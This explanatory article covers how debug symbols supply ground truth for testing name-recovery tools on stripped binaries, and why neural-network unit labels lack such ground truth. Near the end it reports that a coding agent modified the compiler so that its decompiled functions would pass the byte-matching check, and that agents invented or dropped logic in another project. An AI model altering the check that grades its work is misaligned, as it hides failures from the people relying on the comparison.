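# Ground truth for testing labels: debug symbols in compiled programs and neural networks with known mechanisms

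## What is being labelled, and what it takes to check a label

Reverse engineers study computer programs without access to the source code that programmers wrote, and they have built tools that propose names for a program's functions and variables. Interpretability researchers study the insides of neural networks, and they have built tools that propose short descriptions of what a network's internal parts respond to. In both fields a wrong label can be worse than none, so the tools need testing. This requires ground truth, an answer known in advance that testers can score a tool's output against.

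Ground truth is fairly easy to get for programs, because anyone with the source code can compile it, delete the names, and check whether a tool recovers them. Nobody has an equivalent for ordinary neural networks, so researchers have had to build substitutes.

### What a compiled program loses

A programmer writing in a language such as C gives functions and variables names meant for human readers. A compiler turns that text into a binary, a file of machine instructions. Koller and Schmidt (2026) point out in *REFORGE* that each stage of compilation discards information that people need but execution does not. A running program depends on where a value sits in memory, not on whether the programmer called it `total`. Machine code therefore does not include names, comments or types.

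On request, a compiler can save information it would otherwise discard as debug symbols, which link addresses and storage locations to source names and types. On Linux, debug symbols usually follow the DWARF format, which records each function's source name, where the source declares it, and the range of addresses it occupies. Developers use debug symbols to find bugs and typically remove them before release. According to the GNU manual page *strip(1)*, the standard removal tool can delete all symbols or only the debugging symbols, and a developer can first save the debug information to a separate file. The resulting program, called a stripped binary, runs as it did before.

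The two main tools for reading a stripped binary are a disassembler and a decompiler. A disassembler prints the machine instructions as assembly code, one small operation at a time. A decompiler such as Hex-Rays or Ghidra reconstructs C-like code, with loops, branches and guesses at the types. The binary no longer contains the variable names, so the decompiler fills in placeholders, and a line that added `price` to `total` in the source might appear as one that adds `VAR2` to `VAR1`.

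Compilation can erase more than names. *DIRE* (Lacomis, Yin and colleagues, 2019) shows a `for` loop and a `while` loop, with different names for the counter, that compile to the same assembly code, so it is impossible to tell from the binary which one the programmer wrote.

So a naming tool has to guess. The survey *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026) divides function-naming tools into those that recognise known functions by signatures and rules, and those that infer names from patterns learned from other code. According to *BinXSight* (2026), most recent work uses deep learning. Lacomis and colleagues built a system that outputs one name for every placeholder in a decompiled function, on the premise that programmers tend to use the same names in similar contexts. Other tools name whole functions, and some return several candidates. Koller and Schmidt, for example,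 asked seven language models for three ranked names per function.

The unstripped copy keeps the original names, so a tester can measure how often such guesses match them. Lacomis and colleagues report that their system reproduced the developer's variable name up to 74.3% of the time. Matching the original names to the stripped code takes some care.

### What there is to label in a network

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, are set by training. Most current language models are transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pass a vector for each token position through a stack of layers. Each layer reads from this vector, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it.

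The obvious thing to label is a neuron, which has one activation value for each input. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the broader term "unit" for any part of a network that yields a single number per input. A direction in the space of activations is also a unit, since one can measure how far an activation vector extends along it.

The wider notion is useful because neurons are hard to label. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation involves features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, often as directions. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. A network may therefore store more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition,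 and each neuron then helps represent many features. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons can also arise when features do not outnumber neurons.

If superposition does occur, the directions worth labelling lie hidden in the mixture, and the most popular instrument for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a small network trained to rewrite an activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

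h ≈ Dz

Each column of D is a direction, and z lists how strongly each direction is present, with nearly all entries at zero. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction of h, and the second penalises the total strength of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero.

Each learned direction is called a latent. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents, including ones for DNA sequences, Hebrew text, HTTP requests and legal language. The paper, like much of the literature, calls latents features. Keeping the two terms separate is useful because checking a label includes checking whether the latent matches anything the network represents.

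Units also work together in circuits. A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given computation. In one well-studied case, an attention head (a component that moves information between token positions) copies information about each token to the position after it. A head in a later layer uses this information to find the token that followed the current one last time, and predicts that the same token will come next. Descriptions of what a component does, such as "previous-token head" for the first head, are labels too.

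### How a language model writes a label

A label is a short description in words of what a unit responds to or does. People used to write labels by hand after looking through examples, but that became impractical as the number of units grew. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to label each of the 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2. The vast majority of these labels scored poorly on OpenAI's test.

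The method has changed little since. Researchers run the network over a large body of text, record the unit's activation at every token, and pick out passages where it is high. They mark the tokens responsible and ask a language model what the passages have in common. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) collected activations over 10 million tokens and showed the labelling model passages of 32 tokens each. The prompt in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes ten documents that activate the latent and ten that do not. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) gave GPT-5 the 15 responses with the highest activations.

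The resulting labels vary in how specific they are. One latent in the collection by Paulo and colleagues has the label "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence", which is specific enough that a test could show it to be wrong. Another label begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which rules out very little. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on the passages that activate a unit most strongly tend to be concise but miss its weaker activations, while labels based on a broader sample can be too vague to be useful.

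Researchers then score the label, usually with another language model. In simulation scoring, the model predicts the unit's activations from the label. In detection, it picks out the passages that activate the unit, and in fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the unit. In intervention scoring, researchers instead alter the unit and examine how the network's output changes.

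### A function name and a latent's label

Suppose a tool gives the name `read_config` to a function in a stripped binary. Anyone with the source code can check this by looking up the function's original name. The tool was right if that name is `read_config` and wrong if it is `send_password`. If it is `load_settings`, people can argue about partial credit, but they agree on what they are arguing about.

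Suppose a tool gives an SAE latent the label "legal language". Training adjusted the network's weights until it predicted text well, and separate training of the SAE produced the latent's direction. No programmer decided that this direction would stand for legal language, so no source file or other document can settle a dispute over the label. A critic might say that "contracts" fits better, that the latent also responds to something the label leaves out, or that it is a fragment of a larger unit and should not have its own label.

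The critic's objections concern different things, and ground truth might supply an answer to one and not to the others:

- **The unit.** Which neuron, direction or latent is the right one to label?
- **The computation.** Which inputs raise the unit's activation, by how much, and what does the rest of the network do with the result?
- **The words.** Which description fits that computation? This can stay open even after somebody has written the computation down exactly.

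In the easy case, the debug symbols for `read_config` give the function's addresses, the source code shows what it computes, and the developer's name for it gives the words of the label.

For the label "legal language", the unit, the computation and the words are all open to question. Barez and colleagues report that SAE training is sensitive to its starting point and that latents can duplicate or absorb one another, so that a general latent does not activate on cases that a narrower one has absorbed. They warn that a latent people can easily interpret may play no causal role in what the network does next. They also say that calling a feature a "borzoi detector" may be a subjective human choice, and they leave open whether explanations of mechanisms have an objective ground truth. In 2023, OpenAI raised the possibility that some neurons represent concepts people have no words for.

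The same three questions apply to every substitute for the missing source file: transformers compiled from written programs, transformers trained to follow a known circuit, synthetic activations with planted features, and functions or units whose description somebody knows beforehand. Answering one question doesn't necessarily answer the others. For example, an experimenter who generates synthetic activations from chosen directions knows exactly which directions are correct, but may have no verbal description of any of them.

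### Why agreement with activations is not an independent answer

Without a stand-in, a tester can still get evidence by comparing the label with the unit's activations. If "legal language" is right, the latent should fire on statutes and not on recipes. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) had a model predict the activations of 49 latents on ordinary text. The predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 on average when the model had the correct label and at 0.013 when it had a shuffled one, so the labels carried some information about their latents.

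A developer's name for a function exists before anyone runs a naming tool, and the tool's inputs can't change it. A network label has no such independent reference. It is based on activations on sampled text and tested on more activations on sampled text, often drawn in the same way. Testing on new passages will expose a label that fits only its original examples, but it won't expose errors on kinds of text missing from both samples.

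*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron in the language model BERT whose apparent meaning depended on the dataset. On one dataset, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 suggested that it responded to song titles. On 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, the top sentences for the same neuron had nothing to do with song titles. A researcher who both labelled the neuron and tested the label on passages from the first dataset could easily have confirmed it.

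Several labels can also fit one sample equally well. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on pets, and test it on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If the score is the share of activating pictures that fit the label, "animal" is perfect. If it is the share of pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron, "dog" is perfect. "Pet" beats both on a score that counts both kinds of error. But no score computed from those pictures could separate "pet" from "dog or cat", because both labels pick out the same three pictures. Separating them would require a picture of another kind of pet, such as a hamster.

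Most scores also depend only on what activates the unit. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might signal that the next word takes a capital letter or add one to a count of sentences, and the label "full stops" matches its activations equally well either way. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs.

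The way a test is built can also inflate a score. Chen examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public site for SAE latents and their labels. The code that generated the tests marked more tokens in the wrong examples than in the right ones, an average of 3.6 against 1.9 for GPT-2. A rule that ignored the label and only counted marks, given the number used in the wrong examples, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, against 0.838 for language models that had the label. Chen found no sign that the language models were using the count, and does not show that published rankings of latents are wrong. But the absolute score is weak evidence for a label when a rule that ignores the label can score higher.

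None of this tests whether the unit was well chosen, since a score takes the unit as given. Chen cites two studies in which SAEs trained on randomly initialised transformers, or built with random directions, scored close to ordinary ones. A label can apparently match a latent's activations quite well even when the network has learned nothing for the latent to represent.

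## How debug symbols supply the original names

Testing a naming tool against debug symbols takes six steps:

1. Compile the source code with debug symbols switched on.
2. Keep the resulting binary, and strip a copy of it.
3. Run a decompiler on both.
4. Match each function and variable in the stripped output to its counterpart in the named output.
5. Put neutral placeholders in the stripped output, and store the original names separately.
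6. Give the tool the version with placeholders, and score its names against the stored ones.

Most of the difficulty is in matching the stripped copy of the program to the unstripped one. Matching is possible because stripping deletes tables of names but does not move the instructions, so an instruction has the same address in both copies.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Power of Generative Model in Recovering Variable Names*, compare the source code and decompiled code of a function that sends a network packet. One source line, `ip_hdr->ihl = ip_hdrlen >> 2`, writes the length of the packet's header into the header. The decompiler prints this line as `*v29 = (n >> 2) & 0xF`. Matching the two lines shows that `v29` was originally `ip_hdr` and `n` was `ip_hdrlen`. The decompiler made up the name `n` itself, based on the variable's type and the library functions that use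 it.

The procedure requires no hand annotation, so it works on a large scale. Lacomis and colleagues ran it on 164,632 binaries built from C projects on GitHub and obtained 3,195,962 decompiled functions with the developers' names attached. After filtering, they had about 1.26 million functions, which they split by binary, using 80% to train their naming system, DIRE, and holding back 10% for the final test.

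### Function names

Functions are fairly easy to match to their original names. Linux programs use a file format called ELF, which can include a symbol table. This table is separate from the DWARF records and simpler, listing each function's name, starting address and size. A full strip deletes the table but leaves each function at the same address, so a tester who kept a copy of the table can look up the name.

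*XFL* (Patrick-Evans, Dannehl and Kinder, 2021) takes its ground truth from symbol tables in this way. Its dataset has 741,724 functions from 10,047 C binaries, all from packages for the Linux distribution Debian. The volunteers who maintain the packages had already compiled the binaries with various compilers and settings, which makes the collection more varied than one that a single research group builds on a single machine. The researchers left out table entries that did not clearly correspond to one function, such as those that overlapped or had a size of zero.

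The symbol table also records where each function begins and ends, information that a stripped binary lacks. Patrick-Evans and colleagues gave these boundaries to every tool they compared, to measure naming alone. In real use, another program has to find the boundaries first, and XFL predicts a name for any stretch of code it is given, even half a function.

Finding where each function begins and ends can be a lot of work. gambiconf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes an attempt to recover the source code of *Klonoa: Empire of Dreams*, a 2001 game, from its binary alone. The first disassembler found 93 functions. Ghidra found about 300 more, and the count reached 663 after Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code searched for others and the author removed false positives. Some boundaries were wrong, which produced fragments that ran on into the next function. Tools tested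 on a benchmark that supplies the boundaries don't have to do this work.

In the Debian dataset, 73% of function names occur only once, so a tool that picked whole names from its training data would usually be wrong. Patrick-Evans and colleagues therefore split each name into words and score the tool on predicting those words. For example, `make_smooth_colormap` becomes "make", "smooth", "color" and "map". Their automatic splitter also expands common abbreviations. Two of the researchers checked 385 of the splits by hand and judged 80% perfect and 95% at least reasonable.

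For `make_smooth_colormap`, XFL predicted "make", "color", "map" and "random". Three of its four words are in the original name, so its precision is 75%. The original name also has four words, and XFL found three of them, so its recall is 75%. Over the whole test set, with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, precision was 83.5% and recall was 57.5%. The recall figure is a little too high because the correct answers leave out words that are too rare for the vocabulary, so missing those words doesn't lower recall.

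### Matching variables by instruction address

Variables are harder to match than functions because they have no starting address in the code. The compiler keeps a variable in a processor register or in the function's stack frame, the block of memory that holds the function's working values. The decompiler must work out which reads and writes belong to the same variable. It can use the DWARF records for this if they are present, and otherwise it uses heuristics, so its outputs with and without the records can differ in more than names.

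In an example from Lacomis and colleagues, the stripped copy decompiles to a `while` loop with variables `v1` and `v2`, and the named copy decompiles to a `for` loop with variables `i` and `z`. Decompilers also add variables that aren't in the source. They often turn the source line `return (x + 5);` into two statements, one that stores `x + 5` in a new variable and one that returns it. A tester therefore can't match variables between the two outputs by order alone. An earlier method that aligned the outputs with heuristics got only 72.8% of variable names right.

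DIRE's rule uses what the two copies still share. It identifies each variable by the set of instruction addresses that access it. The loop above adds the numbers from 0 to 9 to a running total, and compiles to seven instructions with these addresses, in hexadecimal:

| Address | What the instruction does | Variable it accesses |
|---|---|---|
| 492 | Sets the counter to 0 | Counter |
| 499 | Jumps to the test at 4A5 | None |
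| 49B | Loads the counter into a register | Counter |
| 49E | Adds the register to the total | Total |
| 4A1 | Adds 1 to the counter | Counter |
| 4A5 | Compares the counter with 9 | Counter |
| 4A9 | Jumps back to 49B if the counter is 9 or less | None |

In the machine code, the counter's addresses are 492, 49B, 4A1 and 4A5, and the total's only address is 49E. Lacomis and colleagues list the counter's set slightly differently, as {492, 49E, 4A1, 4A5}, apparently because the decompiler merges the load at 49B into the addition at 49E. The total's set is still {49E}. Because both sets now include 49E, the complete sets are needed to tell the variables apart.

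The variable with the set {492, 49E, 4A1, 4A5} is `i` in the named copy and `v1` in the stripped copy, so the correct name for `v1` is `i`. The same lookup gives `z` as the correct name for `v2`. The rule doesn't depend on the shape of the code, so it works even though one output has a `for` loop and the other a `while` loop.

Lacomis and colleagues found that two variables in a function very rarely have identical sets, and they assign no names when this happens. Variables that the decompiler invented are much more common. The median function in their data has five variables, of which three have an original name. DIRE proposes names for all five, but only those three count towards its score. Lacomis and colleagues reason that marking every name for an invented variable wrong would be unfair, because a name such as `sum` in the `x + 5` example would help a reader, but marking every one right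 would be too generous, because a name such as `filename` would mislead.

For the variables that have original names, the main score counts exact matches. In a function that maps a file into memory, DIRE proposed `fd`, `size` and `buf` where the developer had written `fd`, `size` and `ret`, so two of the three match. Lacomis and colleagues defend `buf` as not entirely misleading, since the variable points to an area of memory that the program can read or write. They also report a character error rate, which is the number of single-letter edits needed to turn the guess into the original, divided by the original's length. By this measure `fname` gets partial credit for `filename`, but `buf` gets none for `ret` because all three letters differ.

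A later system, DIRTY, predicts types as well as names. Its dataset also pairs a decompilation from before stripping with one from after, both made with the commercial decompiler Hex-Rays. Cao and Leach (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Learning for Variable Type Recovery*, repeated the work with the free decompiler Ghidra and found almost the same accuracy on types, 73.5% compared with 73.9% for Hex-Rays. These totals somewhat favor Ghidra because they include variables with no debug information, for which the correct answer was a special label, and Ghidra produced far more such variables. On variables that did have an original type, accuracy was 65.2% with Ghidra and 72.8% with Hex-Rays.

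### Matching variables by byte of memory

DIRE's rule requires each variable in the stripped output to correspond to one variable in the source. Structures can break this correspondence, because a structure groups several values under one name and a decompiler without debug symbols often fails to recover the grouping.

*REBENCH* (Won, Ma and Jin, 2026) gives an example with a structure type, `data`, that has three fields: an integer `a`, a short integer `b` and an unsigned integer `c`. The function has a single variable of this type, `val`, reads three numbers into its fields and returns their sum. Given the debug symbols, Ghidra prints `val.a`, `val.b` and `val.c`. Given the stripped copy, it prints three unrelated variables, `local_1c`, `local_18` and `local_14`. The instructions that access `val` include those for all three fields, so none of the three variables is accessed by the same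 set of instructions as `val`, and there is no match under DIRE's rule.

REBench, a benchmark by Won and colleagues, matches variables by position in memory instead. For each function in the named copy, the tester records every variable's name and type against each byte it occupies in the stack frame, so an integer at bytes 0 to 3 produces four identical entries. The tester files these entries under the function's starting address, then decompiles the stripped copy and looks up the entry for each variable's position in the stack frame.

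Ghidra's placeholder names happen to show the positions. They contain hexadecimal offsets, and 1c, 18 and 14 are four bytes apart. An integer takes four bytes and a short integer two, and compilers normally leave two bytes empty after `b` so that `c` starts at a multiple of four. The 12 bytes of `val` therefore line up like this:

| Bytes of `val` | In the source | In the stripped output |
|---|---|---|
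| 0–3 | `a` | `local_1c` |
| 4–7 | `b`, then two empty bytes | `local_18` |
| 8–11 | `c` | `local_14` |

All three lookups fall within `val`. In Won and colleagues' published algorithm, each entry holds the name and type of the whole variable, so all three placeholders get the name `val` and the type `data`. The benchmark also keeps the offsets, which Won and colleagues suggest using for a harder test in which a tool has to recognise that the three variables belong together and rebuild the structure.

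Won and colleagues give two reasons against taking the original names directly from the DWARF records, without the decompiler. The first is that the decompiler already uses DWARF to reconstruct the stack layout of the named copy, so they consider a separate DWARF answer key redundant. Such a key could also miss the ways a decompiler reinterprets variables. The second, stronger reason is that a decompiler often shows a different number of variables from the source, and a naming tool can only name the variables in the decompiler's output. If the answer key followed DWARF, a tool given `local_1c`, `local_18` and `local_14` could have to match a list with only one variable.

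Some earlier researchers decompiled the copy with debug symbols and based the test on that output. REBench also objects to this practice, because even with the names hidden, the output can still show that three values belong to one structure, which nobody analysing a stripped program would know. REBench takes the tool's input from the stripped copy and uses the named copy only for the answers. Its rule does not cover a variable that the compiler keeps only in a register, because that variable has no bytes on the stack to look up.

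Even when the original name is undisputed, the score for a proposed name depends on how the tester counts matches and errors. REBench counts synonyms as matches, which it finds with a database of related programming words. In an example from Won and colleagues, the original function name is `extract_trim_name` and the tool proposes `get_file_name`. They accept "get" for "extract", and "name" matches exactly, so they count two hits and one miss. That gives a precision of 1.0, a recall of 0.66 and an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, of 0.8. Patrick-Evans and colleagues also count extra words as errors, so the word "file", which isn't in the original name, would lower precision to two thirds and F1 to about 0.67.

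### Recompiling checks the code but not the names

Reverse engineers can also check their work without debug symbols, by compiling their reconstructed source code and comparing the result with the original binary. Hobbyists who rebuild old video games call this matching decompilation. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) describes the goal as C code that the game's own compiler, run with the same settings, turns back into exactly the bytes of the released program.

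A test with a clear pass or fail suits AI agents, which can try repeatedly without a person grading each attempt. Lewis (2026) reports in *Decompiling a Nintendo 64 Game in 84 Days* that every function of *Snowboard Kids* now has C code that compiles to the original machine code. The sequel had taken him 596 days. He attributes the difference partly to AI and partly to his own experience and help from other hobbyists. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that by October, people with AI agents were finishing such projects so quickly that decomp.dev, a site where hobbyists tracked their progress, announced it was closing.

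The check catches errors that are easy to miss by reading. Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, describes using agents to decompile a first-person shooter. After a month they had covered about 80% of the game, which could start, show its menu and load maps. The code was "extremely readable" but wrong, because agents had invented logic, removed logic as unnecessary, and given functions the wrong types. A separate agent reviewed the work, but it tended to accept departures from the original when the agent that made them had justified them in a comment. Heumann then added an automated comparison with the original. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, 83% of the game's functions now match byte for byte.

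Agents sometimes try to bypass the check. On the *Klonoa* project, Claude Code modified the compiler when it met difficult functions, and the author at first accepted this as plausible for such an early game. More experienced hobbyists recognised it as cheating, since the comparison is only meaningful if the compiler stays fixed.

Even a genuine match can't show whether a function's name is right, because the compiler discards the name. Lewis, in *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, gives an example from *Snowboard Kids 2*. The reconstructed function, `func_800B0858_1DD908`, takes a number, raises it to 4 if it is lower, and passes it to another function. It compiles to exactly the right instructions, but as Lewis points out, this doesn't explain what the function is for or why the minimum is 4. Someone could rename it `set_volume` or `send_password`, and it would still compile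 to the same instructions.

The *Klonoa* project stores its guessed function names in a configuration file, separate from the C code. A collaborator had Claude Code guess these names from the assembly code before anyone had decompiled the functions. The byte comparison checks the C code but not the names. gambiconf calls the names reasonable, but there is no original list to compare them with.

Running the game can help with names, though it leaves room for error. The same author let Claude Code play *Klonoa* and watch the game's memory. The agent saw a value go down whenever the character took damage, and wrongly concluded that the character drops a collected stone when hit. The author describes this as the agent mistaking *Klonoa* for a game like *Sonic*.

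If a developer accidentally left symbols or debug information in some version of a game, hobbyists can read the original names from them. Otherwise they have to choose names themselves. The administrator of decomp.dev, quoted by Koebler, lists "cross-referencing resources for symbols or debug information" among the things recent AI models do much better.

### The unit, the computation and the words

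Debug symbols therefore provide more information than a byte comparison can. They show which unit to label for functions, such as `read_config`, and for most variables, because the compiler recorded where it put each one. The exceptions arise when the decompiler adds a variable for `x + 5` or splits `val` into three. The tester then has to decide what counts as the right unit.

The source code determines what each unit computes. A reader can check that `ip_hdrlen` holds the length of a header by tracing where its value comes from and where it goes, or by running the program and inspecting the value.

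`ip_hdrlen` is not the only good name for that variable, but the programmer chose it before anyone tested a tool on it. Unless the tool has already processed a copy of the same code, it can reproduce the name only by inferring from the instructions what a programmer would have called the variable.

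## Where ground truth from debug symbols is missing, ambiguous or too easy

The `read_config` example was easy because one function in the source became one function in the binary. Optimising compilers often break that correspondence. Even where it holds, the developer's name may be only one of several good names, and the tool's training data may have included the same function. These problems greatly affect scores. F1 scores for AsmDepictor, a function-naming tool, range from 0.05 to 0.715 across papers.

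Alves-Foss and Venugopal (2022), in *The Inconvenient Truths of Ground Truth for Binary Analysis*, examined more than 50 papers and found that many did not explain how they obtained their ground truth. Some researchers had adjusted their tests without mentioning it. The script that scored one well-known tool for finding function boundaries marked a function's length as correct whenever it was too short. Alves-Foss and Venugopal suspect this was a workaround for a difference between compilers, since Intel's compiler counts the padding after a function as part of it and gcc does not.

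### Functions and variables that do not match the source

Compilers offer several optimisation levels. At O0 a compiler translates the source roughly line by line, while at O3 it rewrites the program extensively to make it faster. For example, the encryption function `ocb_encrypt` has about 200 instructions at O1 and more than 400 at O3 (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Enhancing Function Name Prediction using Votes-Based Name Tokenization and Multi-Task Learning*).

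Compilers often optimise a program by inlining functions, which means copying a function's body into the functions that call it. If the compiler inlines `checksum` into `send_packet`, and nothing else calls `checksum`, the binary may have no separate `checksum` function. A tool that names the combined code `compute_checksum` has described part of it correctly, but the only correct answer on record is `send_packet`. Alves-Foss and Venugopal recommend scoring the program as compiled, without counting inlined functions or variables that the compiler has removed.

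A compiler can also turn one function into several. When Alves-Foss and Venugopal built the GNU assembler with Intel's compiler at O2, the function `integer_constant`, which reads a number written in a given base, became five functions. Four handle bases 10, 16, 2 and 8, and the fifth, which nothing calls, handles any other base. The multiplication in the source line `number = number * radix + digit` became a four-bit shift in the base-16 version and an addition of the number to itself in the base-2 version. The symbol table lists all five functions as `integer_constant` with a numbered suffix. If a tool named the base-16 version `parse_hex`, that name would be more informative than the developer's, but it would score zero because the two names have no word in common.

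In the same program, `fix_syms` has two entry points. Callers that pass arguments on the stack enter at the first, where two instructions load the arguments into registers. Execution then continues to the second entry point, eight bytes later. Callers whose arguments are already in registers enter there. The symbol table lists two functions, but the source has only one. If a naming test treated each entry in the table as a separate function, a tool would have to infer the name `fix_syms` from two load instructions.

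Compilers may also store parts of a function far apart. Pang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Optimal Use of Exception Handling Information for Function Detection*, found that each part then gets its own symbol and its own call frame, a record that helps a program recover from errors. Counting every symbol or call frame as a function therefore gives too many functions. A jump usually connects the parts, so they merged two parts if the jump between them could not be one function handing control to another. This removed nearly 95% of the false function starts that call frames had introduced.

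Some researchers take their ground truth from a disassembler instead, but disassemblers make mistakes even when they have the symbols. Alves-Foss and Venugopal compared IDA Pro's list of function starts with the symbol table in about 57,000 unstripped binaries, and the two differed in 19% of cases. Ghidra missed a function that was listed in the symbol table, `yyalloc`, whose only instruction is a jump to the library function `malloc`.

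Other researchers modify the compiler. According to Alves-Foss and Venugopal, Pang and several of the same co-authors altered the gcc and clang compilers for a separate study of nine analysis tools. The altered compilers recorded which bytes were instructions, where functions began and where jumps led. This ground truth comes directly from the compiler, but the method works only for compilers that someone has altered, and the changes may have to be redone for a new version. Alves-Foss and Venugopal prefer symbol tables and DWARF records, and would drop any binary whose ground truth remains in doubt.

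Variables disappear more often than functions when compilers optimise code. Won and colleagues compiled the projects in their benchmark, REBench, at every optimisation level. For 64-bit PC processors (x64), they counted 4.64 million functions and 5.92 million variables at O0, compared with 3.99 million functions and 2.28 million variables at O1. Compilers remove some variables and move others into registers, where REBench's stack-based matching can't find them.

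A variable can also survive in the machine code while its debug record is lost or incomplete. Assaiante and Di Luna (2023) studied this in *Where Did My Variable Go?* using randomly generated C programs. They first compiled 5,000 programs at several optimization levels and ran them in a debugger, which uses debug symbols to show a running program in terms of its source. They counted the source lines where the debugger could stop and the variables whose values it could show, and compared both counts with those at O0.

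This comparison measures how much information is missing, but not how much of the loss a better compiler could have avoided. Some optimisations destroy a value for good, so the O0 version can't serve as an answer key for the optimised one. Assaiante and Di Luna therefore wrote three rules for cases in which the information ought to be there:

1. If the program passes a variable to a function whose contents the compiler can't see, the debugger should be able to show the variable at that call.
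2. If a line computes a value and stores it in global memory, the debugger should be able to show the variables that contribute to it, provided they are constants or the compiler must preserve them for later use.
3. Once a variable's value has become unavailable, it should not reappear later unless the program assigns the variable again.

They tested the rules on 1,000 generated programs. With gcc, between 13.6% and 15.8% of the programs broke each rule at some optimisation level. With clang, 32% broke the second. They reported 38 faults to developers, who had confirmed 24 by the time the paper appeared, 21 in the compilers and three in debuggers. In one case, moving an assignment to before a loop made the variable's value visible without changing the machine code, so identical machine code can come with different debug information.

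Only some of these losses affect a naming test. About half involved variables with a constant value, which often leave nothing in the machine code to name. Roughly a quarter involved variables that were still in a register or in memory. The decompiler may show a placeholder for such a variable, but the tester has no original name to compare it with. Under the rule that Lacomis and colleagues used for DIRE, the tester would leave this placeholder out of the score, as if it matched no variable in the source code.

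### Names that are not the only right answer

Two competent programmers will often name the same function differently. Won et al. and Zhang et al. both cite a 2020 study by Feitelson et al., which put the probability that two developers choose the same name at 6.9%.

A tool can do better than 6.9%, because it can always propose the most popular name. If developers choose name *i* with probability pᵢ, two of them agree with probability Σpᵢ². Such a tool agrees with a randomly chosen developer with probability max pᵢ, which is never lower than Σpᵢ². Suppose one name has a probability of 20% and sixteen others have 5% each. Two developers then agree 8% of the time, but the tool matches a developer's choice 20% of the time.

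If two developers choose the same name 6.9% of the time, no single guess can match more than √0.069, or about 26%, of developers. The chance of agreement is the sum of the squared probabilities of each name, and the square of the largest probability can't exceed that sum. To beat 26%, a tool would need information about the particular developer, such as the project's naming habits, or previous exposure to the code.

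Some names are much more predictable than others. In functions that DIRE had not seen in training, it proposed `len` for 60% of the variables that developers had named `len`. For variables named `new_node`, it most often proposed `node` (48%), and `new_node` was not among its five most frequent proposals.

This kind of test relies on what Artuso, Di Luna and colleagues (*In Nomine Function*, 2019) call the "sensible programmer" assumption: developers choose function names that express what each function does and its role in the program. Artuso and colleagues think this is usually true, but point out that a function that sorts an array by quicksort could reasonably be called "quick sort", "quick array sort" or just "sort". Their test counts only the words in the developer's chosen name as correct.

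To see how much this matters, they applied their naming system to Mirai, a program that takes over devices for use in network attacks. Its source code has leaked, so they could compare each proposed name with what the function does. On Mirai's 74 functions the system had an F1 score of only 0.157, but some of the names that it lost points for were reasonable:

| Developer's name | Proposed name | What the function does |
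|---|---|---|
| `checksum_generic` | crc | Computes a checksum |
| `util_memsearch` | find | Finds a string in memory |
| `attack_get_opt_ip` | addr | Returns an IP address |
| `has_exe_access` | read pid file | Opens a file belonging to a running process |

In a second program, the educational ransomware Gonnacry, the proposed name was sometimes better than the original. The system proposed "get path" for `get_desktop_environment`, which returns the path of the desktop folder. Artuso and colleagues also defend "copy file" as a name for both `encrypt` and `decrypt`, because each function copies a file's contents into another file in encrypted or decrypted form. But a person investigating ransomware would want to know about the encryption, so the low score seems fair. Artuso and colleagues knew the right answers when they judged the names, and they give examples without counting how many names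 were acceptable. Their check makes it likely that F1 understates the system's usefulness, but doesn't show by how much.

Benoit, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe similar cases for a newer system, BLens. It gave the name `key_file_dump` to a function the developer had called `get_config`, and the name scored zero. Benoit and colleagues consider the proposed name more precise, because the function returns its configuration in a structure called GKeyFile.

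They also give an example where preparing the answers made one worse. A function in a file editor was named `removeFromEdited`, but "edited" was not in the test's vocabulary of 1,024 words, so the correct answer became "remove from". BLens proposed `text_delete`, which describes what the function does, and again scored zero. Scores that give credit for synonyms or similar meanings can help in such cases, but they have flaws too. With one that Benoit and colleagues tried, leaving the function `execute` unnamed scored higher than calling it `shell`, although it runs a shell script.

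### Functions the tool has already seen

Different programs often contain the same functions because programmers copy code and use the same libraries. Lacomis and colleagues split their data by binary, but this overlap meant that many test functions had still appeared in training.

They therefore also reported separate scores for functions whose entire body had appeared in training, where DIRE reproduced 85.5% of variable names, and for the rest, where it reproduced 35.3%. The overall figure of 74.3% is a weighted average of the two, which implies that more than three quarters of the scored names came from the first group. Recognising functions in that group takes little training, since DIRE still got over 40% of their variable names right with only 1% of the training data.

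Lacomis and colleagues argue that the overlap is realistic, since reverse engineers often meet programs that contain well-known libraries. That is a good reason to report the 85.5%, but the 35.3% is the relevant figure for how well DIRE names unfamiliar code.

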